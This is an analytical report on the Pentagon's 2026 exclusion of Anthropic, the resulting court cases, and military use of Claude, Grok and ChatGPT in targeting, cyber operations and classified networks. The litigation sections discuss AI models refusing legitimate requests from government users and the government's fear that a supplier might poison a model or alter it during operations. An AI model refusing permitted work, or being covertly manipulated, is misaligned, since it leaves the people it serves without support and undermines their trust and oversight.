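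The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the Pentagon to use, but the second implied that the Pentagon could not do without it. The California judge took the second as evidence that Hegseth did not really believe Claude was that dangerous. The two positions are partly compatible, because an army may depend heavily on a supplier it has come to distrust. But forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software would do little to prevent sabotage, so compulsion makes sense only if the Pentagon trusted the product and objected to the contract.

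Amodei publicly refused the terms on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms.

### The orders of February 27 and the designations

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period.

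A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed such a ban.

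Agencies obeyed the president at once. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Treasury, the State Department and others moved to stop using them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

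In a March 2 memorandum, Michael warned that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Two days later, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The judge found the two documents hard to reconcile. Together, they make it difficult to tell whether the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic or was still bargaining with it.

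### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's case starts from the fact that voters can remove the people who decide how their country fights, but not the managers of a software company. Few people would want the maker of a fighter jet to choose which targets it may hit. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepted in a statement from the institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that it cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

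The argument is stronger in an emergency, because "lethal autonomous warfare" is not a precise term. If a hundred drones attack a ship and software decides which to shoot first while an officer watches, someone has to decide whether the contract allows this. If the supplier decides, it has a say in the battle. The ship's crew would not have time to call the supplier, but according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

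Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking with a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. Still, a commander could reasonably be alarmed to learn during an operation that a supplier might think the operation breached the contract.

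Even if the government buys from another company instead of Anthropic, it may still end up using Claude, because a contractor may have built Claude into its own product. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, but the judge pointed to existing rules that appear to do so.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to prefer a supplier with fewer conditions, and nobody in the litigation denied that it could choose one. But they are much weaker reasons to treat Anthropic as a possible saboteur, because the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years and had recorded no supply chain concern about the company before March 2.

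The comparison with a fighter jet can also support Anthropic's position. If a manufacturer knows that its jet breaks up above a certain speed, the air force wants to be told, and might well accept a contract that forbids flying faster. Anthropic presented its limit on autonomous weapons as a warning of this kind. The argument is weaker for the limit on surveillance, which rests on a view of what the law should forbid. In a democracy, the legislature normally decides that, although a company need not help with everything the legislature has failed to consider.

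### The two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. The California case concerned section 3252 of the law on the armed forces. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, challenged a notice under section 4713 of the law on public contracts.

Section 3252 dates to 2010, when Congress worried that the global trade in information technology left military systems open to attack. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of such adversaries. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably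 available and tell Congress which ones he considered.

Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition that covers sabotage by "any person" and ends its list of harmful acts with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". An agency normally has to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting, but can postpone both if an urgent national security interest requires it. Only the D.C. Circuit can review the agency's decision. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls the statute rarely used and points out that the Pentagon chose it over winding down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

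It is hard to describe an American company with a Top Secret clearance as an "adversary", but "any person" plainly includes Anthropic, so the remaining question is whether the company might "manipulate" its product. This difference in wording probably helped the Pentagon in the Washington court, but the two courts also disagreed about the facts that mattered.

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the requirements of section 3252.

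The technical evidence was one-sided. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic said in sworn statements that it had no access to a deployed model and could only offer a newly trained replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it.

The government did not contest any of this, but it changed its argument. On March 17 Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk of updates, and by the summer the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

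This left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular. Michael's memorandum had based this claim largely on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which is speech the Constitution protects.

The procedure was also poor. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its head of intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measures.

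Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, keep it, or accept any limit on its use. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Although the judgment protects a company that objects publicly, the Pentagon can still replace it with one that doesn't.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict.

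At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He gave most weight to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, rather than those in the contract. Anthropic had disabled some tasks, such as help with making biological or nuclear weapons, and had trained the model to follow its constitution. Katsas noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Those incidents and the dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when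 needed.

Katsas called it "deeply sobering" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation, and had given the company a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

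An untimely refusal is a more plausible worry than sabotage. A model trained to be careful could decline a legitimate request during a battle even if no one at Anthropic wanted it to. But testing can reduce this reliability problem, which affects every supplier that trains its models to refuse some requests. The refusals at the CDC, which the government cited repeatedly in California, came from the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. Calling safety training "manipulation" is a stretch when the supplier has published its purpose and the customer tests the result.

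In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority's reading of the statute, arguing that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words described different threats.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply chain risk. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse has her arguing that it did, almost certainly a slip, since that was the majority's position.)

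On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

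The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it unless the full court steps in. The California judgment still blocks Trump's ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

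### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

On February 27, the day of Trump's order, OpenAI signed an expanded version of its 2025 agreement that let the Pentagon use its services across classified networks. OpenAI said it had secured limits on autonomous killing and on spying on Americans, largely the same subjects that Anthropic's limits covered. The Intercept, which obtained the contract documents, reports that the agreement ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. Both accounts can be true if the contract forbids those uses only when they are already illegal.

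In a memo to his staff that day, later published by The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not neutral, since the Pentagon had just cut off his company and signed with its main competitor. But the published parts of the contract give little reason to think OpenAI won a restriction that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic.

A released update to the agreement, labelled P00003, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as designed for national security and says they "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day.

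OpenAI denies agreeing to this language. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours of The Intercept contacting OpenAI, and days later said the document was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

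The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its reporting on the company calls for some care. But OpenAI has itself confirmed that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. The only uncertainty is whether OpenAI agreed. The signed February 27 version has a section with the same title, but the government blacked out all of its text, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's denial.

The request for "minimal refusal rates" is ambiguous. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes, which would make it useless to a targeting team. It might also refuse to summarise a report on explosives, which an army needs for routine, harmless reasons. The request could mean fixing either problem. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI safety engineer who criticised OpenAI's policy change in 2024, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards".

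Whatever OpenAI agreed to, the request for minimal refusals is consistent with the argument that won in the D.C. Circuit. Minimal refusals would remove limits from the model itself, as an "any lawful use" term does from the contract.

### Employees go to court

On March 13, 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, a competitor of their employers. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018, by contrast, had put pressure on their own company.

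In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". Lin cited them when she found that the measures would discourage others from speaking. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also supported Anthropic, which suggests that the company's position reflects more than Silicon Valley's distaste for the military. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case.

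The employees may have helped Anthropic in California, but they had less power over military AI than the protesters of 2018. Their briefs asked a judge to restrain the government and did not threaten their employers with resignations. The briefs also did not loosen OpenAI's new contract. They could show a foreign government that some of the people who build American models have misgivings about how the Pentagon treats suppliers, but not that their employers would withhold the models.

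### Can such limits reassure a rival?

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic meant what its usage policy said, because the company kept to its two limits under threat of losing a great deal of money. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The refusal may also have won the company some admirers, and the government pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue that spring, but the company could not have counted on either in February.

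A rival state mainly wants to know what the American military can do, which depends little on one company's sincerity. Anthropic's limits would have offered foreigners very little even if the company had won every argument. One protected only Americans from mass surveillance, and the same contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Only the limit on lethal autonomous warfare restrained something a foreign army might fear, and Anthropic tied it to the shortcomings of current models.

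The limits were also hard to enforce, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its model. If an officer had used Claude in a forbidden way on a classified network, Anthropic would have learned of it only from a leak or an admission. Anthropic could then have sued or stopped supplying new models, but the Pentagon would still have had the model it already had received.

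A refusal trained into the model is a better restraint because it works without anyone monitoring how the model is used. But a foreign government cannot verify that restraint, because it cannot test a model on a classified network. The Pentagon can also ask for a model that refuses less, and it has done so.

The government easily got around Anthropic's refusal. It had another supplier under contract the same day, and other companies' models have since replaced Claude in military systems. It did not need to use the Defense Production Act, and nobody knows whether a court would have let it force a company to supply an unrestricted model. One company's limit could restrain the Pentagon for long only if its model were much better than the others, or if the other leading developers insisted on the same limit.

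The designation could also mislead a rival in the other direction, because a company that the Pentagon has formally excluded might look like the most civilian of the American developers. But the D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), states that the Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024. News reports that month said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. White House officials were meanwhile discussing with Amodei other ways to work together on Mythos.

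Rivals gained some benefit from the lawsuits, which revealed more about the military's use of Claude than any published policy had. The California judgment encourages this openness by protecting companies that criticise the Pentagon in public. The D.C. Circuit's ruling discourages it, because a supplier that fears exclusion may keep its objections private or drop them. Outsiders could not then tell whether a quiet supplier had obtained limits on military use or had stopped asking for them.

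## Commercial models in operations and on classified networks, 2026

American forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and began an air war against Iran on February 28. Press reports connected Claude to both operations, and the Pentagon has credited Grok with a role in the air war. Over the following months, the Pentagon signed up more suppliers and moved its targeting software off Claude.

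A rival can observe much more of the military's use of commercial models in 2026 than it could of the experiments in 2023, but the quality of the evidence varies. One official has confirmed under oath that Maven Smart System runs a commercial model. Others have confirmed in general terms that AI tools supported the Iran campaign, but officials have disclosed very little about what the models did. Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources, and some is inferred from how Maven works.

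### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On February 13 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the Venezuela raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters said in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story and that the Pentagon, the White House and both companies had not yet responded.

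Two sources in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) gave a similar account, saying the military used Claude during the raid as well as in the preparations. Neither Axios nor the Journal could establish what Claude did, and the Journal called its role unclear, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, so it may have done the same here, but nobody has reported that it did.

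No official has plainly confirmed the story. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, came closest on a podcast in March. He recalled that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid whether its AI had been involved, and that he had then wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a request in "the next fight like this one" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). His alarm suggests that Claude played a part in the raid.

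Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir outside routine technical discussions. The two accounts may describe the same conversation, which Anthropic considered routine and the Pentagon took as a warning.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The military could keep using Claude during a six-month phase-out.

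Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed during the campaign that the military was using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through large amounts of data in seconds, DefenseScoop reported. His forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then. Cooper did not name a product, and the military said that people made the final decisions.

Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, later told a conference that American forces had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use of the system rose 89% from one month to the next. Daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what this use had produced, and a spokesperson described only general functions, such as searching and summarising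 intelligence reports and drafting possible courses of action.

The official figures show that staff relied heavily on language models, but not which model they used or how often its output influenced a strike. Only unnamed sources have connected Claude to particular tasks. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Three people familiar with Maven told the Washington Post that the system, with Claude built into it, was helping to find targets in real time and rank them. Two of them said military planners used Maven and Claude together daily across most of the armed forces, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

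The Decoder summarises reports in the Post and the Guardian that Maven suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates, recommended weapons based on stock levels and past performance against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. These claims concern Maven as a whole, and parts of it other than Claude could have done much of this. Defense One, for instance, describes Claude mainly as an interface that coordinates the rest. The reports therefore do not show that Claude chose the targets.

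The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, thought it "highly likely" that analysts had used Claude in the campaign to detect patterns and provide guidance. It based this on Claude's role in Maven and Maven's role in the military. The inference is sensible, and the press reports support it. Foreign intelligence analysts could make the same inference about any model they knew was connected to Maven, even without evidence of its use in a particular strike.

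### Grok and the first four days of the war

The most specific official statement about a named model comes from a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April over the gas turbines that power its data centres near Memphis. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and filed a sworn statement by Stanley.

According to C4ISRNET (2026), Stanley said that Grok was deployed in Maven to support missions "including targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". He also said that American forces had fired more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war, and called this a testament to the efficiency that Grok's government edition had made possible. He did not explain how Grok was used in combat.

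It is unclear from this statement whether Grok helped with those 2,000 strikes, although news reports took it to mean that. According to the news site Spill, the statement credits Maven's "workflows" with enabling the strikes and gives no dates for Grok's use. Other evidence suggests that Grok arrived later. Two weeks before the war, Axios reported that Claude was the only model available on classified systems. After the war had begun, CSIS wrote that Anthropic had powered Maven's language-model features up to that point. Both models may have been running by the end of February, but Claude probably did most or all of this work in the first four days. Stanley also had a reason to emphasise Grok, because the government was trying to protect xAI's power supply.

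In October xAI told an appeals court that American forces depend on Grok for "targeting operations" in an ongoing conflict. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) notes that the brief does not name the conflict. xAI has an obvious motive to present itself as indispensable, because it expects to lose billions of dollars if its turbines stop. But a rival can now connect Grok to targeting without a leaked document, because xAI and the Pentagon have both done so publicly. Stanley's statement also describes Grok's government edition as using "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, which gives the rival an official reason to consider the public model closely related to it.

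### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing at least 175 people. An investigation has found the United States responsible, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The school building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, Defense One reported.

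There is no public evidence that a language model put the school on the target list. An outdated database would also mislead human planners, and armies made such mistakes before they had AI. Defense One argues more narrowly that Maven lets the military move from a list of targets to strikes faster than people can check the list. The United States struck about 1,000 targets that day. Twenty analysts could spend ten minutes on each in a shift of just over eight hours, but ten minutes may not be enough to discover that someone fenced off a building a decade ago.

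Stanley acknowledged the risk without discussing Minab. He argued that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes, which is true if the people have time to check the machine's output and the machine has current information.

### Eight suppliers for classified networks

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy commercial AI on its classified networks. The War Department's updated release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is included because Elon Musk had merged xAI into it. Some reports, including Martin (2026), *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven companies. The Pentagon's first announcement also listed seven, and the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later.

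Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply closed frontier models, and Nvidia and Reflection supply open ones. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, and Oracle is also mainly a cloud provider. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use" at impact levels 6 and 7; level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were still finalising their contracts, so the agreements did not mean that the military was already using all eight. The announcements gave no payments or start dates. According to a June government memo in the turbine case, reported by Gizmodo, only three proprietary frontier models, including Grok, could support critical missions on both secret and top-secret networks.

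### Replacing Claude

Removing Claude took about as long as the Pentagon had planned. Michael told reporters on September 10 that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would move by the end of the month. Vincent reported that Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago". In August, unnamed officials told the New York Times that the military had replaced Claude in close to 100% of the systems using it. Michael's lower figure is more reliable because it is later and comes from a named official with no reason to understate his progress.

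Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. He had spent months fighting Anthropic, and the Pentagon has published no comparison of the models. But if users had found ChatGPT or Grok plainly worse, more complaints would probably have appeared in the press by then.

The change was harder for the Pentagon's contractors. In mid-July the Air Force warned them to remove all Anthropic products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1 or risk losing business. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and leave the products in place, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the Times story. A Pentagon official called the reprieve temporary. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on any one language model.

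When the dispute began, some observers feared a serious loss of capability. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* that American forces had gained operational experience with these tools that China's lacked, and that worse access to the best models could undermine it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected some disruption but thought a comparable model would be good enough. He seems to have been right for intelligence and planning.

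### GenAI.mil

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant to offer commercial models for unclassified work to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available. Officials promised that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, but the dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out.

ChatGPT and Grok joined the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both had approval for impact level 5. OpenAI's version, ChatGPT Mil, is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, such as filling in travel forms.

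By May more than 1.3 million people had used the portal, according to the Pentagon. They had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in five months, an average of between 15 and 75 each, or at most about one every two days. Many people had evidently tried the portal a few times, while a smaller number may have used it constantly.

Officials who spoke to Vincent in September disagreed about GenAI.mil's value. One refused to look at staff work that had not been through AI at least once. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. This official complained that GenAI.mil could not read an email inbox, did not let other software connect to its models, and did not let the official build agents. But the Pentagon counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, and in July its staff were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build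 them. Access may differ between users, or many of those agents may be very simple.

Most of this work is ordinary administration, such as travel forms, and gives the military little advantage over a rival. But the portal makes it harder to separate military users from everyone else. The Pentagon described ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience", and a logistics officer may use it to plan ammunition shipments much as a retailer would use the public version to plan deliveries.

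### Mythos and the demand for cyber capabilities

Cyber operations were the main area where the government did not want to lose Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An intelligence agency can use such a model to patch its own systems, or to break into someone else's before the owner finds the flaw.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was allowed to use Mythos on an "experimental" basis, despite the Pentagon's ban, to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials said the tests included how well Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. One former official said that stopping the tests would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

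In April, while Anthropic was suing the government, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior officials at the White House, and both sides called the meeting productive. On May 1 Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but described Mythos as "a separate national security moment". In June the administration barred foreigners, including some of the engineers who had built the model, from using it, and lifted the ban two weeks later.

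The government could enforce its exclusion of Claude because other models did similar work, but it made an exception for an Anthropic model it could not easily replace. This gave Anthropic some bargaining power, though not on the limits it had fought over.

A rival has particular reason to worry about these models because it cannot see the attack being prepared. Satellites may show bombers moving to a new base, but they cannot show an NSA team using Mythos to search for a flaw in a power company's software. A responsible defender would also run the same search.

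### NATO and European forces

On November 17, OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's communications agency access to its advanced cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. This is about 10 billion a day, half of Maven's peak during the Iran war. Checking software involves reading a lot of code, so a high token count does not mean the work was equally important.

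The work seems to have been useful. Zorz (2026) reports in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that the software's maintainers confirmed 95% of the AI-flagged issues they assessed. This suggests few false alarms among those issues, but does not show how many real flaws the models missed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also works with European and Ukrainian cyber agencies. Russia, which is at war with Ukraine, is unlikely to regard that work as neutral, even if it is entirely defensive.

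OpenAI presents Daybreak, the programme behind this work, as help for "trusted defenders". In the same month, however, a NATO-affiliated cyber centre in Estonia used Daybreak and AI agents in Crossed Swords, an exercise in offensive cyber operations, according to *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026). *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed the agents with OpenAI's help. Practising attacks is a normal way to learn how to stop them, but it also teaches people to attack, and a foreign observer cannot tell which skill they will use.

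European developers have moved in the same direction. The French company Mistral had explicit rules against weapons-related content when Klyman compared developers' policies. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German maker of military AI and drones, to develop models for defence. By early 2026 it also had a framework agreement to supply the French armed forces.

A European supplier gives France some protection against decisions made in Washington. The two weeks in June when foreigners could not use Mythos are a good reason to have one. British and Canadian forces get similar protection from Meta's open Llama models, which they have had permission to use since 2024.

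### What several interchangeable suppliers change

At the start of 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. If Anthropic had withdrawn it then, Maven's users would have lost their language model until Palantir could connect another. Michael told the podcast that he now wanted every supplier on "the same exact terms" because he needed "redundancy". With several models already connected, the Pentagon can lose one supplier and continue the same work with another.

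One company's refusal to do military work no longer keeps the military from getting the capability, and it gives the company little power to negotiate limits if a competitor will accept the work without them. A company may still be right to refuse for its own reasons. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI in March over surveillance and lethal autonomy, which she thought deserved more deliberation.

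The Pentagon's quarrel with its main AI supplier in 2026 caused months of extra work, but the military had language models throughout. Rival governments can therefore no longer take such a quarrel as a sign that American military AI will fall behind.

Adding more models does not remove all of the Pentagon's dependencies. Palantir connects all of Maven's models to the military's data, so a dispute with Palantir would be much more disruptive than one with OpenAI. Competing models can also share buildings and power. In its October brief, xAI told the court that its Mississippi facilities support Claude and Gemini as well as Grok. If those facilities lost power, the copies of these models already on classified networks might keep running, but the companies could take longer to train replacements.

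## How Iran and China have treated American AI companies, 2026

In 2026 Iran attacked several of the large, conspicuous data centres that run commercial AI. It said they supported its enemies' military and intelligence work, and it later threatened 18 companies by name. China, which is at peace with the United States, publicly criticised the American military's use of commercial AI. Iran's actions are stronger evidence of how a rival regards these companies than China's statements are, but Iran also had reasons to attack American businesses in the Gulf that had little to do with AI.

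### The drone strikes of March 1

Before dawn on March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, also suffered damage. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

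AWS first blamed a fire at one Emirati site on falling "objects", according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. On March 2, AWS attributed the damage to drones. Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes had damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water used to fight the fires had ruined more equipment.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one fire or power cut should not disable two zones. A bank with copies of its systems in two zones can normally keep operating if one fails. But the strikes badly impaired two of the three Emirati zones at once, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026), so a customer whose only copies were in those two zones could lose both.

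Banking, payment and delivery apps and business software failed across the region. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and digital platform stopped working, though the bank blamed a regional IT disruption and did not name AWS. Ten days later the Emirati data centres had still not fully recovered. It is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military operation.

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, claimed responsibility. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fars, an Iranian news agency, said the IRGC had attacked the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. The Intercept (2026) describes the aim as to "highlight" that role. This makes more sense, because the IRGC would learn little about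 the centers by attacking one but could use the attack to accuse them publicly.

Iran almost certainly meant to hit the Emirati sites. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges this "highly likely" because Iran had hit other Gulf targets fairly precisely and its drones could easily find something as big as a data centre. The evidence that Iran meant to hit the Bahrain facility is weaker. AWS said a drone had landed near it, and Murphy, in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, thought it less clear that Iran had aimed at it. Fars said the strike was deliberate, but Iran would have had good reason to claim that even if the strike had been an accident.

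### Twenty-nine sites and eighteen companies

On March 11 Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the IRGC, published a list of "enemy technology infrastructure" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* counts 29 sites on it: six belonging to IBM, five each to AWS and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle.

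Tasnim gave a reason for each site. Desmarais (2026) found in *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* that Tasnim had picked most of them because they developed AI or coordinated cloud services in the region. It listed four offices of Oracle, IBM and Google for allegedly providing infrastructure to "military entities". The list also included Nvidia's engineering centre in Tel Aviv and other workplaces that are not data centres.

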